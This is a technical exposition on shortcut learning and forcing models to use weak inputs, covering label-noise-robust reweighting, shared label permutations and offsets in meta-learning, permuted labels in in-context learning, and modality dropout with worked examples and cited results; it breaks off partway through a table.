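A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" is compared with real waterbirds on land. Its features are far from theirs, so it gets a low weight. On clean Waterbirds data, where equal weighting would give every example a weight of 1, waterbirds on land had an average weight of 10.19 and landbirds on land had an average of 0.31.

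Jo and colleagues compared POTER with two methods that retrain only a network's last layer. AFR gives more weight to examples that the first network handles poorly. KNN-RAD first corrects suspicious labels by looking at the most similar examples. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Dataset | Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| Waterbirds | KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
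| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
| CelebA | KNN-RAD | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

They also flipped labels only in the minority groups. As the flip rate rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, presumably because most of the similar examples it consulted had wrong labels. At the 60% rate, POTER still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA. Flipping 60% of the minority labels changes only about 3% of all the labels in Waterbirds, so a low overall error rate doesn't guarantee that the important examples are labeled correctly.

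POTER's advantage over END is larger on clean data than on noisy data. With 30% noise on CelebA, POTER scored 78.2% and END scored 77.8%, each in its own paper. POTER also depends on good minority examples as a reference. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when a group is missing from the validation set.

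## Label changes that the model must read from context

Flipping labels independently weakens every cue by the same factor, so a deterministic shortcut remains the best predictor. But a random label change can make a shortcut useless if the same change applies to a whole group of examples and the model can determine the change from context. Much of the evidence comes from meta-learning, where a model trains on many small tasks so it can learn a new one from a few examples.

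Each task has *support* examples, which the model sees with their labels, and *query* examples, which it has to label. For instance, the task might be to say which way an object in a photograph is facing, measured from a reference direction that differs from object to object. A model that has never seen the object needs the support examples to work out the reference direction. In training, however, the model sees the same objects many times, so it can learn to recognise each one, remember its reference direction and answer from the query photograph alone. It then gets every training answer right but fails on new objects.

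Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, distinguish this *memorisation overfitting* from *learner overfitting*, where the model uses the support examples, but in a way that works only for the training tasks. They point out that a model that memorises relies on one of its two inputs, the query, because that input is enough to solve the training tasks. Withholding an input can force a model to use the rest, but a model can't answer a query it hasn't seen, so they changed the labels instead.

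### One random change for the whole task

Before each training task, the program picks one random change and applies it to both the support and query labels. For class labels, the change is a permutation, so cats might be class 0 in one task and class 1 in the next. For numeric labels, it is the same offset added to every label.

Suppose the program measures angles on a scale where 10 is a full turn, and picks one of four equally likely offsets: 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If the query's true angle is 3, its label could be 3, 3.25, 3.5 or 3.75. A model that sees only the query has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of uncertainty about the label. Now suppose the model also sees a support photograph with a true angle of 7 and a label of 7.5. The offset must be 0.5, so the query's label is 3.5, and no uncertainty is left.

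If the program drew a separate offset for every photograph, the model could learn nothing about the query from the label of 7.5. Its best guess would be 3.375, the average of the four labels, however many support examples it had. The table describes a model that can already work out the true angles.

| Inputs the model uses | One offset per task | Separate offset per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 2 bits, squared error 0.078 | 2 bits, squared error 0.078 |
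| Query and support examples | 0 bits, squared error 0 | 2 bits, squared error 0.078 |

Rajendran and colleagues state the idea in terms of conditional entropy, $H(Y\mid X)$, which is the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once the input $X$ is known. Cropping or rotating a photograph usually leaves it unchanged. A random change $\epsilon$ to the label raises it. If $Y'$ is the new label, and each pair of input and new label could have come from only one combination of $\epsilon$ and old label, then

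$$H(Y'\mid X) = H(Y\mid X) + H(\epsilon).$$

Because $\epsilon$ is independent of the data and changing the labels loses no information, $H(X,Y') = H(X,Y) + H(\epsilon)$. Subtracting $H(X)$ from both sides gives the result.

The equation also holds for separate offsets, as the first row of the table shows, so higher conditional entropy alone doesn't make a label change useful. The model must also be able to resolve the uncertainty by reading the support examples, which is why the change must be shared.

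The number of bits also doesn't measure how strongly training discourages the shortcut. Offsets of 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 add 2 bits too, but a model that ignored them would have a squared error of only about a millionth. Even the offsets in the example add very little to a query-only model's error on a scale of 0 to 10.

Permuting classes has a larger effect. Five classes have 120 possible orders, or 6.9 bits, but a query can have only five labels, so the uncertainty about its label rises by at most $\log_2 5 = 2.3$ bits. The one-to-one condition fails here because several orders give the same query the same label. With the classes permuted, a model that uses only the query is right 20% of the time, but one that compares the query with the support examples can still be right every time.

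### Classification with and without shuffled labels

Common meta-learning benchmarks for image classification already shuffle the class labels between tasks, so Rajendran and colleagues tested the idea by removing the shuffling. In the first version, they divided the training classes into fixed groups and kept the label order fixed. In the second, they kept the groups but shuffled the labels within each one. In the third, they also drew new groups of classes for each task, as the benchmarks normally do.

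They mostly used MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a method that learns a good set of starting weights. For each task, the program takes a few gradient steps on the support examples, measures the loss on the queries, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next adaptation works better. Each task had one support example per class. Accuracy on new classes, in per cent, was:

| Dataset and method | Fixed groups, fixed labels | Fixed groups, shuffled labels | New groups, shuffled labels |
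|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (handwritten characters), MAML | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Mini-ImageNet (photographs), MAML | 30.2 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, prototypical networks | 32.5 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet, matching networks | 33.8 | 33.8 | 39.8 |
| D'Claw (objects in a robot hand), MAML | 72.5 | 79.8 | 83.1 |

D'Claw tasks have two classes and the others have five. On Mini-ImageNet, shuffling the labels accounted for 12.5 of MAML's 15.8-point gain, and the groups and images were the same in both versions. This is the clearest evidence that a shared label change works. The D'Claw result also supports this, but each test split had only two objects.

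Prototypical and matching networks classify a query by finding the most similar support examples. Shuffling made no difference to them because they can't attach a fixed label to a class. They still gained about 5 or 6 points from new groups, so variety among the tasks helps even when the model can't memorise labels.

Shuffling labels isn't always necessary. With early stopping, MAML learned to use the support examples on Omniglot, which has 1,200 training characters, even when the labels were fixed. The outcome can also depend on the random seed. In two otherwise identical Mini-ImageNet runs with fixed labels, one model memorised the answers and the other learned from the support examples but failed on new classes.

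### Offsets for numerical labels

Numerical labels are a harder test because there are no classes to shuffle. Rajendran and colleagues began with sine curves. They divided the input range into ten separate intervals and gave each its own curve, so the input alone identified the task. Adding the same random offset, between $-1$ and 1, to all the labels in a task helped MAML adapt faster and more accurately.

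They then used the object-direction task, with greyscale photographs from the Pascal3D dataset. Without weight decay, shared offsets reduced MAML's mean squared error on new objects from 3.74 to 2.34, averaged over five runs. With weight decay, the offsets reduced it only from 5.39 to 4.99. Weight decay had apparently made the data too hard for the model to fit, and removing it lowered the error slightly more than the offsets did. The 5.39 figure came from an earlier paper, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows how much a poor baseline can change how useful a remedy appears.

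The amount of noise also affected the results. Offsets drawn from a continuous range narrowed the gap between training and test error, but partly by raising the training error. Four possible offsets worked best with MR-MAML, a version of MAML that limits how much information the model can store in its weights, and two worked best with ordinary MAML. Using more made both methods perform worse. Rajendran and colleagues suspect that the additional offsets made the gradients too noisy. In theory, a model could use the support examples to remove any shared offset, but until it learns how, the offset acts like ordinary label noise.

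### Does a shared offset teach the model anything?

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation*, object that learning an offset is too easy because the model only has to adjust one constant, its bias. It could memorise the angle for every training photograph, use the support examples to find the offset, and add the two together. This gives the right answer on every training task, but the memorised angles are useless for a new object. The model therefore has to read the support examples, but it needs to learn only the offset from them.

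They propose two conditions for a useful change to a task. First, the model's predictions must depend more on the support examples than before. Second, the changed queries must carry information about the best starting weights that the original queries did not. With $\theta_0$ for the starting weights, $D^q$ for the query examples and $g$ for the change, the second condition is

$$I(\theta_0;\, g(D^q) \mid D^q) > 0.$$

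A shared offset provably meets the first condition but not the second. Anyone with the original labels and a random number generator could produce the new labels, so the new labels can't add any information about the task.

Their alternative, *MetaMix*, is a form of Mixup that blends each query with a support example from the same task, either as raw inputs or as features inside the network. The program then adjusts the starting weights using the blended examples instead of the queries. This meets the second condition because it brings in information from the support examples.

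Yao and colleagues compared the methods on the object-direction task and on predicting how strongly a chemical compound acts on a protein. The drug scores below are averages over four groups of test tasks, and higher is better.

| Method | Direction error, 10 support examples | Direction error, 15 support examples | Drug activity, squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to tasks | 3.10 | 2.41 | 0.27 |
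| Shared offset | 2.55 | 2.15 | 0.29 |
| MetaMix | 2.44 | 2.00 | 0.32 |

On the direction data, the shared offset achieved most of MetaMix's improvement, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap. On the drug data, it achieved only about a third. The tasks may explain the difference. A new object's unknown reference direction acts much like an offset, so practice at reading offsets is useful there. In the drug data, the input describes the compound but not the protein. If the same compound appears in tasks for several proteins, it already has several right answers and the query alone doesn't determine which one applies, so there may have been less memorisation to prevent.

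The second condition seems too strict as a test of whether a change is useful. Permuting class labels fails it for the same reason as adding an offset, since the permutation is random and independent of the data. Yet permutation alone raised MAML's accuracy on Mini-ImageNet from 30.2% to 42.7%, so a change can clearly help without adding information in Yao and colleagues' sense. They also note that shuffled labels greatly reduce overfitting. In their experiments with fixed labels, MetaMix raised accuracy on the same kind of task from 32.9% to 38.5%, but the two papers used different set-ups, so this doesn't show that permutation is better.

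### How quickly the model recovers its answers

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation*, call the protection from permuted labels "short-lived". Their evidence concerns the few gradient steps that a model takes on each task, not whether memorisation returns later in training.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on bird photographs with a simplified version of MAML and measured accuracy on 100 five-class tasks before and after each step. With fixed labels, a network was right 28% of the time before it had seen any support examples, against 20% for guessing, so it had memorised some answers. With permuted labels, accuracy started near 20%, rose sharply after one step and hardly changed over the remaining four. They conclude that the network recovers its memorised answers almost at once, and that this keeps it from learning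 more in the later steps.

Under permuted labels, a network can't do better than guessing until it has used the support labels. A sharp rise after one step could also mean that the network has already learned features that separate the birds and needs only that step to attach the right labels to them, which is what MAML is designed to do. The shape of the curve is therefore not enough to distinguish fast learning from the recovery of memorized information.

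Wang and colleagues also offer a remedy. Before the network adapts to a task, their program removes the weights that most affect the loss on the queries, which slows the initial rise. It then adjusts the starting weights using gradients from several of these reduced networks and the full one. With one support example per class, accuracy on the bird data was 72.1%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary image augmentation. The reduced networks also make the gradients more varied, which Wang and colleagues consider part of the benefit, so the improvement doesn't prove that recovered memories were the problem.

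Neither paper overturns the main claim of Rajendran and colleagues. A shared label change makes a query-only rule fail, and Yao and colleagues prove that it increases dependence on the support examples. Rajendran and colleagues also claim that such changes help the model generalise by giving it more varied tasks. This is well supported for new groups of classes but weaker for offsets. Both objections arise because a model can read the change from the support examples and still rely on something it memorised for everything else.

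### Permuted labels in language models

In in-context learning, a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The examples play the role of the support set. But the model can often ignore them, because it can infer the task from a label such as "positive". *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested this in models that take audio as well as text by shuffling the labels among the examples in the prompt, so that each recording had the label of another. On two classification tasks, one with two categories and one with four, the models used the examples mainly to learn which labels were allowed and how to format an answer.

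*Symbol tuning* replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols during training, so the model has to infer the symbols' meaning from the examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports training four models, with 8 to 540 billion parameters, on 22 datasets and about 30,000 symbols. The models got better at learning unfamiliar tasks from examples, especially when the prompt had no instructions or meaningful labels. On some datasets, they also regained the ability to follow examples with reversed labels, which they had lost when trained to follow instructions.

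Agrawal and Ganapathy (2025), in *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning*, directly compared symbols with permuted labels. They used SALMONN, a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts speech and text. Each prompt contained an instruction, a definition of every class, up to five written examples and a spoken query. In the permuted version, the definitions moved between classes from one training step to the next. "Neutral" might mean approval or happiness in one step and criticism or sadness in another, but the examples and query in a prompt always used the same definitions. At test time, every class had its normal meaning.

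They trained on either sentiment (three classes) or the purpose of each utterance in calls to a bank (18 classes). They tested on those tasks and on finding names of people, places and other entities. The table gives F1 scores with five examples in the prompt. F1 combines missed and false labels into a single measure out of 100.

| Trained on | Tested on | No further training | Normal labels | Symbols | Permuted labels |
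|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Bank calls | 12.5 | 19.3 | 22.6 | 47.0 |
| Bank calls | Sentiment | 28.3 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| Sentiment | Named entities | 1.1 | 11.4 | 17.3 | 21.5 |
| Bank calls | Bank calls | 12.5 | 52.5 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| Sentiment | Sentiment | 28.3 | 64.7 | 63.2 | 54.3 |

Permuted labels gave the best score on all three unfamiliar tasks, but the advantage was large only for bank calls. The gain over the untrained model is also exaggerated in the first row, because that model did better with one example (31.6) than with five. On the tasks the model had trained on, permuted labels gave scores 7 to 10 points lower than normal labels did. This drop is expected, because a label's usual meaning helps whenever it stays the same.

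The scores with fewer examples show that the model came to depend more on its prompt. When the model was trained and tested on bank calls with permuted labels, its score rose from 14.1 with no examples to 45.8 with five. With normal labels, it rose only from 38.0 to 52.5. However, Agrawal and Ganapathy chose the examples in each prompt for their similarity to the query, so a model could do well by copying the label of the closest example without working out what the classes mean. The experiments also cover only one model, so it isn't clear how far the result extends to others.

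Researchers continued to use the method in 2026. In *Koa-decision*, Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026) trained language models to classify a request by producing a single reserved token. The prompt explains which class each token stands for, and these assignments change between training examples. When the assignments stayed fixed during training, the models tended to associate each token with one class and failed when the assignments changed. *RepICL* (2026) permutes class labels within each training task for the same reason.

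The same principle applies to inputs. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes a model that estimates how likely a prediction is to be correct, partly from a list of 128 numbers representing each sentence. During training, the program shuffles these numbers into a new order for each sequence of sentences, and uses that order for every sentence in the sequence. The model can still compare sentences within a sequence but can't memorise what any one number means. Without the shuffling, the model did poorly on new datasets. With it, the model still did slightly worse than one that didn't use the numbers.

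In *Teaching VLMs to Localize Specific Objects from In-context Examples*, Doveh, Shabtay and colleagues (2024) trained models to find a particular object in a new image after seeing it in a few others. They replaced some category names with personal names, such as "Elizabeth" for an aeroplane, and report that this substantially improved performance. *FOCUS* (2026) objects that such names reduce generalisation, because a model has not learned an invented name for a new category. That would be a problem if each category kept the same invented name throughout training, since the model could learn the name as a synonym. If the name changes from task to task, the model cannot learn it in advance and has to look at the examples.

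## How modality dropout works

Shuffling labels between tasks forces a model to read an input that it could otherwise ignore. Modality dropout does this more directly by blanking the other inputs on some training steps. It reliably teaches a model to use a weak input on its own, but in theory the model can still rely on a strong shortcut when all the inputs are present.

### The algorithm

Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *ModDrop*. Their network recognised Italian hand gestures from four streams: video of each hand, body pose and audio. They first trained a separate network on each stream, then joined the networks with shared layers and trained the whole on incomplete examples. A training step in the versions that followed looks like this:

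1. For each example, draw a random mask that determines which streams to show.
2. If the mask hides every stream, restore one.
3. Replace the hidden streams with a blank, usually zeros.
4. Compute the usual loss against the unchanged label, and update the weights.

At test time, the network gets every available stream. ModDrop rarely needed step 2 because it hid each of the four streams independently with a probability of 10%, so all four were hidden together in only 1 in 10,000 examples. About 66% of examples kept all four streams, and only 0.4% kept just one.

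Three later studies used higher rates. In *When More Modalities Hurt*, Zafar, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2026) diagnosed truck engine faults from technicians' notes, sensor readings and fault codes. They hid each stream independently 20% of the time, applied the same mask to the whole batch, and restored the notes if all three were hidden. In *MSNN-LINet*, Clinger (2026) classified indoor scenes from colour and depth images. An example could lose its colour or its depth, but never both. In *Training Strategies for Modality Dropout Resilient Multi-Modal Target Speaker Extraction*, Korse, Elminshawi and colleagues (2025) isolated one person's voice from a recording of two people. The network had two cues for identifying that person, a short voice sample and a video of the lips. It received both cues, only the sample or only the video with equal probability.

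With two streams, these rules give the following mix of training examples, in per cent. The rows for Clinger assume that the program hides colour and depth equally often.

| Rule | Both streams | First stream only | Second stream only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar and colleagues (notes, fault codes) | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Clinger, 48% dropout (colour, depth) | 52 | 24 | 24 |
| Clinger, 80% dropout (colour, depth) | 20 | 40 | 40 |
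| Korse and colleagues (voice sample, video) | 33 | 33 | 33 |

### What to put in place of a hidden stream

A blank can be a block of zeros, a mask token or a learned placeholder, as *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) notes. Zeros are simple, but they may already mean something. In a list of fault codes, for example, a row of zeros means that the truck reported no faults. Zafar and colleagues avoid this confusion by blanking the output of each stream's encoder instead of the raw input.

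Clinger chose zeros over learned placeholders so that a missing stream would add nothing when the network sums filtered signals from colour and depth at each layer. The filters have no constant term, and the program leaves blanked examples out of the averages used to normalise that stream, so its contribution is exactly zero. A learned placeholder could instead lead the network to develop a special response to missing data. Clinger's experiments don't test this reasoning, because they compare dropout schedules and not types of blank.

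A program can also replace a missing input with an estimate. *LRMM* (Wang, Niepert and Li, 2018) combined modality dropout with a network that reconstructs missing product images and reviews for a recommendation system. Later layers may find a reconstruction easier to use than zeros, but it can't add information about the particular product beyond what the remaining inputs provide.

Chumachenko, Iosifidis and Gabbouj (2022), in *Self-attention fusion for audiovisual emotion recognition with incomplete data*, tried weakening streams as well as removing them. One variant replaces a stream with zeros. Another multiplies one stream by a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and the other by $1-\alpha$. A third replaces a stream with random noise.

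Scaling a stream removes much less information than blanking it. If the sign of a number reveals the label, it still does so when the number is scaled to 30% of its size, and a flexible network can learn to rescale it. Scaling therefore makes a shortcut less available but no less predictive, except when $\alpha$ is close to zero. Chumachenko and colleagues applied zeroing and scaling together, so their scores don't show whether scaling helped.

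### What the loss rewards

Let $S$ be the set of streams shown, $x_S$ the example with all other streams blank, and $\pi(S)$ the probability of drawing that set. Training with dropout minimises

$$L(f) = \sum_S \pi(S)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x_S),\,y)\big],$$

which is an average of ordinary losses, one for each combination of streams. Neverova and colleagues wrote their goal as a plain sum over all combinations. Calculating every term at every step would be expensive, so they used random masks to train on one term at a time.

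Suppose the network can recognise a blank and is flexible enough to treat each combination differently. An example with stream A blank never looks like an example with A present, so the network's answers for one combination place no limit on its answers for another. It can then minimise each term of the sum separately. With cross-entropy, the best answer for each combination is the probability of the label given the visible streams:

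$$f^*(x_S) = P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x_S) \quad\text{for every } S \text{ with } \pi(S) > 0.$$

The dropout rate affects how quickly the network learns each combination of streams, but the best prediction for each combination doesn't depend on it. When all the streams are present, the best prediction is $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x_A, x_B)$, as in ordinary training. If A is a deterministic shortcut, A alone determines the label in the training data, and B adds no information about it.

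Modality dropout changes how B is trained. In ordinary training, modality competition can leave B's encoder with little gradient. Hiding A raises the loss, and the network can then reduce it only by using B. This pushes the network to learn B, but not to prefer B when A is also present.

### A missing stream and a misleading one

Take two classes and two streams. Stream A is always right in training, but right only half the time in deployment. Stream B is right 90% of the time in both. The ideal model trained with dropout has three rules, with these accuracies in per cent:

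| Streams shown | Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Follow A | 100 | 50 |
| A only | Follow A | 100 | 50 |
| B only | Follow B | 90 | 90 |

In deployment, the model is 90% accurate when A is withheld but only 50% accurate, no better than guessing, when A is left in. A points to the wrong class in half of the examples, and the model gets all of those wrong, although it would get 90% of them right from B alone.

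Minority examples don't necessarily help. If A were right 95% of the time in training and its errors were independent of B's, A would still be right in 68% of the cases where the two disagreed, so the best rule would still be to follow A. The best rule changes only when A becomes less reliable than B in training.

If A becomes unreliable, perhaps because a sensor has moved, the user can switch it off and a network trained with modality dropout will still work, though a person or another program has to notice the problem first. A network trained without dropout may not work with A switched off, because it may never have learned to use B and was never trained with an input blanked out.

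*Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) distinguishes a missing stream, which contributes nothing, from a corrupted one, which may supply unreliable evidence. A network can learn to discount corrupted input because it often looks unusual, but a misleading stream can look normal. Grass that a network has learned to associate with cows, for example, looks just as normal under a horse. A network that scores well with missing or corrupted streams may therefore still rely on a shortcut.

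### When the same weights serve every combination

Real networks share weights across combinations of streams, so what they learn from B alone also affects how they process A and B together. This can weaken the shortcut.

A small linear model shows how. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let $x_A = y$, and let $x_B$ equal $y$ in 90% of examples and $-y$ in the rest. The model predicts $\hat y = w_Ax_A + w_Bx_B$, hidden streams are zero, and training minimises squared error. The weight on B is the same whether or not A is visible. If training shows both streams, A only and B only equally often, the loss is lowest when

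$$2(w_A-1) + 0.8\,w_B = 0, \qquad 2(w_B-0.8) + 0.8\,w_A = 0.$$

The table compares the solution with ordinary training and with a program that hides A in 60% of examples and never hides B. Accuracies are percentages.

| Training | $w_A$ | $w_B$ | Both streams, training | Both streams, deployment | B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal mix of the three combinations | 0.81 | 0.48 | 100 | 50 | 90 |
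| A hidden 60% of the time | 0.48 | 0.65 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The equal mix gives B a substantial weight, but the model still follows A whenever the two disagree. Once the program hides A more than 45% of the time, B has the larger weight. The model then stops following the shortcut, so its accuracy on complete training examples falls from 100% to 90%. This works only if the program singles out A, and anyone who knew to do that could get the same 90% by leaving A out altogether.

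The result also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy and no limit on the weights, $w_A$ would keep growing because A is never wrong in training, and the linear model would still end up following A. Weight decay or early stopping could prevent this.

Neverova and colleagues derived a related effect for a network with one layer. If each stream is a single number and the program keeps each with probability $p$, the expected loss $\tilde E$ is approximately

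$$\tilde E \approx pE - c\,p(1-p)\sum_{k\neq m} w_kw_mx_kx_m,$$

where $E$ is the loss with all streams present and $c$ is a positive factor that depends on the output unit. When two streams are positively correlated, giving them weights of the same sign lowers this loss. When they are independent, the products average to roughly zero. Dropout therefore encourages a network to spread its reliance over streams that carry the same information. But a shortcut and a core feature both correlate with the label, so the term supports both of them.

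Dropout can also lower accuracy on complete data, even when there is no shortcut to remove. The network has limited capacity, so units it uses to recognise B alone are not available for combinations of A and B. The network also trains on fewer complete examples, because some have an input blanked out.

### Evidence that neglected streams recover

In Neverova and colleagues' gesture experiment, the network trained without ModDrop fell from 96.8% accuracy to 38.4% when tested without body pose. With ModDrop, it reached 92.8% in the same test. ModDrop also raised accuracy from 84.1% to 92.6% when audio was missing, and from 53.1% to 73.3% without either hand. Accuracy with all the streams present was almost unchanged. The baseline also used ordinary dropout, which blanks individual numbers at random, so the gains came from removing whole streams during training.

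They also cut handwritten digits into quarters and treated each quarter as a stream. When three of the four quarters were covered, modality dropout reduced the error from 68.0% to 24.9%, although less than 0.5% of the training examples showed only one quarter. Presumably the network learned much of what it needed from examples with one or two quarters missing.

The tests in both experiments removed streams or added speckled noise, but none made a stream misleading. Modality dropout helped much less with noise than with missing streams. When noise covered half of the body-pose data, it raised accuracy only from 93.3% to 94.3%, because the network was already accurate without it.

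Chumachenko and colleagues tested nine ways of combining audio and video to recognise seven emotions. In the design with the best overall result, modality dropout raised accuracy from 18.6% to 58.1% with audio alone, from 22.8% to 72.8% with video alone, and from 76.0% to 81.6% with both. Accuracy with both streams rose in six designs and fell in three. One design stayed at 13.3% on video alone with or without dropout, so the way a network combines its streams can prevent dropout from helping at all when one is missing. These tests removed a stream or, in separate runs, replaced it with noise.

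**Colour and depth.** Clinger trained networks from scratch on 4,845 pairs of colour and depth images from 19 types of indoor scene. Four of the runs used dropout. One kept the rate at 48% throughout, one raised it to 48% after 20 epochs (passes through the data), and two raised it steadily over the first 30 epochs, one to 48% and the other to 80%. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the scene types.

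| Dropout schedule | Both streams | Colour only | Depth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Constant, 48% | 43.2 | 32.9 | 33.7 |
| Delayed, 48% | 43.8 | 33.7 | 36.5 |
| Gradual, 48% | 45.2 | 33.7 | 35.7 |
| Gradual, 80% | 44.1 | 35.1 | 37.3 |

Every dropout schedule more than doubled accuracy when the network was tested on either stream alone. With dropout, accuracy nearly matched that of separate networks trained on a single stream, which reached 36.0% with colour and 37.4% with depth. These tests covered missing streams but not misleading ones.

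The effect on accuracy with both streams is much less certain. Clinger writes that every schedule improved it, but the constant schedule scored 0.3 points below training without dropout. The gradual schedule's 1.7-point advantage shrinks to 0.2 when the average weights images equally instead of scene types. Clinger gives only one score per schedule and no measure of variation between runs. Raising the dropout rate from 48% to 80% improved accuracy with each stream alone but lowered it by 1.1 points with both. Clinger attributes the drop to the network seeing too few complete pairs, as one would expect when capacity and training are limited.

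The network trained without dropout depended on both colour and depth, not on colour alone, since removing either stream cut its training accuracy by 75 to 80 points. Part of that drop may have occurred because the network was never trained with blank inputs. A network can have usable features for one stream and still fail when the other is missing.

Clinger also trained on a larger dataset, 100,000 frames from the ScanNet collection of indoor scans, where the network more clearly underused one stream. Without dropout, the network reached 99.8% with both streams, 94.6% with colour alone and only 27.4% with depth alone. With dropout, depth alone reached 97.3% and the score with both streams stayed at 99.8%. The depth images contained nearly all the information the network needed, but the network trained without dropout made little use of them.

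Zafar and colleagues split 885 cases, covering five classes of engine fault, into five parts and tested on each part in turn. Accuracy was 65.3% with technicians' notes alone, 67.9% with fault codes added, and 68.8% with modality dropout as well. The paper emphasises the gain of 3.5 points over notes alone, but dropout accounts for only 0.9 of those points. Even the full gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

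According to the abstract, fusion with dropout raised accuracy on fuel-system faults from 15% to 38%. But the discussion gives 37% for notes and fault codes, apparently without dropout. With 60 fuel-system cases, the remaining difference is about one case. The fault codes account for nearly all of the improvement, probably because they name a component that a vague complaint doesn't.

All the streams were present in these tests, and none was deliberately misleading, so the results only show how dropout affects ordinary accuracy. They are weak evidence that it helps. Zafar and colleagues argue that their network can also handle missing streams, which is plausible given how they trained it, but they report no tests of this.

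Korse and colleagues trained networks to extract one voice from a mixture of two, using a voice sample and video as cues. They compared dropout with ordinary training and with *multi-task training*, which runs every example three times (both cues, voice sample only, video only) and averages the three losses. Dropout estimates this average by sampling combinations of cues. The table shows how much each network improved the ratio of the target voice to everything else, in decibels. These networks could use the whole recording, including sound from after the moment they were processing.

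| Training | Both cues | Voice sample only | Video only | A third of video frames missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.5 | 3.3 | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| Multi-task | 14.6 | 12.7 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| Modality dropout | 13.9 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 13.4 |

Networks built for only one cue scored 12.9 with the voice sample and 13.9 with video, so dropout almost matched both. Dropout lost 0.6 decibels when both cues were present. Multi-task training avoided that loss and did as well or better in most conditions, but it required three passes per example.

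Dropout was more dependable than multi-task training when Korse and colleagues changed the normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals. In one version designed for live audio, dropout scored 12.2 with only the voice sample, while multi-task training scored 8.4. The two methods have the same average loss over combinations, so something else must explain the difference. It may be how they handled missing inputs. In the multi-task tests, the encoder processed an all-zero video or recording, which normalisation could turn into a misleading signal. With dropout, zeros replaced the encoder's output. The batch sizes also differed, at 7 for multi-task training and 20 for dropout.

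The main tests removed a cue or some video frames, but none supplied the wrong person's voice or lips. A further test came closer to supplying an unreliable cue. The network extracted a voice using video, then used its own imperfect output as the voice sample after the video disappeared. The networks trained with dropout did best, but this test didn't include a clear cue to the wrong speaker either.

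### A test with misleading words

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder?*, provide the comparison that the other studies lack. They trained a small language model to classify a speaker's sentiment as positive or negative from words, voice and face. Each time a clip came up in training, the program chose one of the seven possible combinations of these streams with equal probability and replaced the missing streams with learned placeholders. The prompt also listed the missing streams, so the model could easily recognise a placeholder.

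They then picked out test clips where the words pointed to the wrong answer but the voice or face pointed to the right one, as in sarcasm. The table shows the same model's percentage accuracy on these clips with and without the words.

| Dataset | Clips | All streams | Words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI | 36 | 22.2 | 63.0 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 20 | 16.7 | 86.7 |
| CH-SIMS | 31 | 38.7 | 68.8 |
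| CH-SIMSv2 | 73 | 59.4 | 83.1 |

When all three streams agreed, the model was right on 90% to 98% of clips. This is close to what the worked example predicts. The model had learned to judge sentiment without words, but followed the words when they were present.

The sets are small, and selecting clips with misleading words is bound to make the words look harmful. In the CMU datasets, the labels for what each stream conveyed came from separate models rather than people. Words are also legitimate evidence of sentiment, so this is over-reliance on a useful stream rather than a pure shortcut. Because the comparison is within one model, it can't show whether random blanking reduced that model's reliance on the words, but it does show that training on every combination of streams isn't enough to remove that reliance.

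Wang and colleagues also ran the trained model on each stream separately at test time, and let a confident judgement from the voice or face override the combined answer when that judgement disagreed with the words. On CMU-MOSI, accuracy on the conflicting clips rose from 21.7% to 33.9%, while accuracy on clips where the streams agreed fell from 94.1% to 92.5%.

The paper's main method, CoVeR, instead trains the model to predict what each stream conveys on its own, and skips the loss on the combined answer when the voice or face confidently disagrees with the words. Unlike random blanking, this directly changes what the model learns to do when all the streams are present. On the conflicting clips in CH-SIMS, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 47.7%, but the model still followed the words on about half of them. The method needs separate labels for each stream, and someone must specify in advance which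 stream dominates.

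## Choosing which input to drop, and how often

Modality dropout needs a rule for which input streams to hide and how often. Hiding a stream trains the network to work without it, so hiding the weaker stream can make the network rely even more on the stronger one.

The small linear model from the previous section shows the effect with two new streams. Stream A matches the label in 90% of examples and stream B matches it in 80%, with independent errors. In the last three rows of the table, the program hides one stream in half of the examples. The last two columns give the average squared error.

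| Stream hidden | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error, both streams working | Error if A becomes random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1.18 |
| B, the weaker | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.32 |
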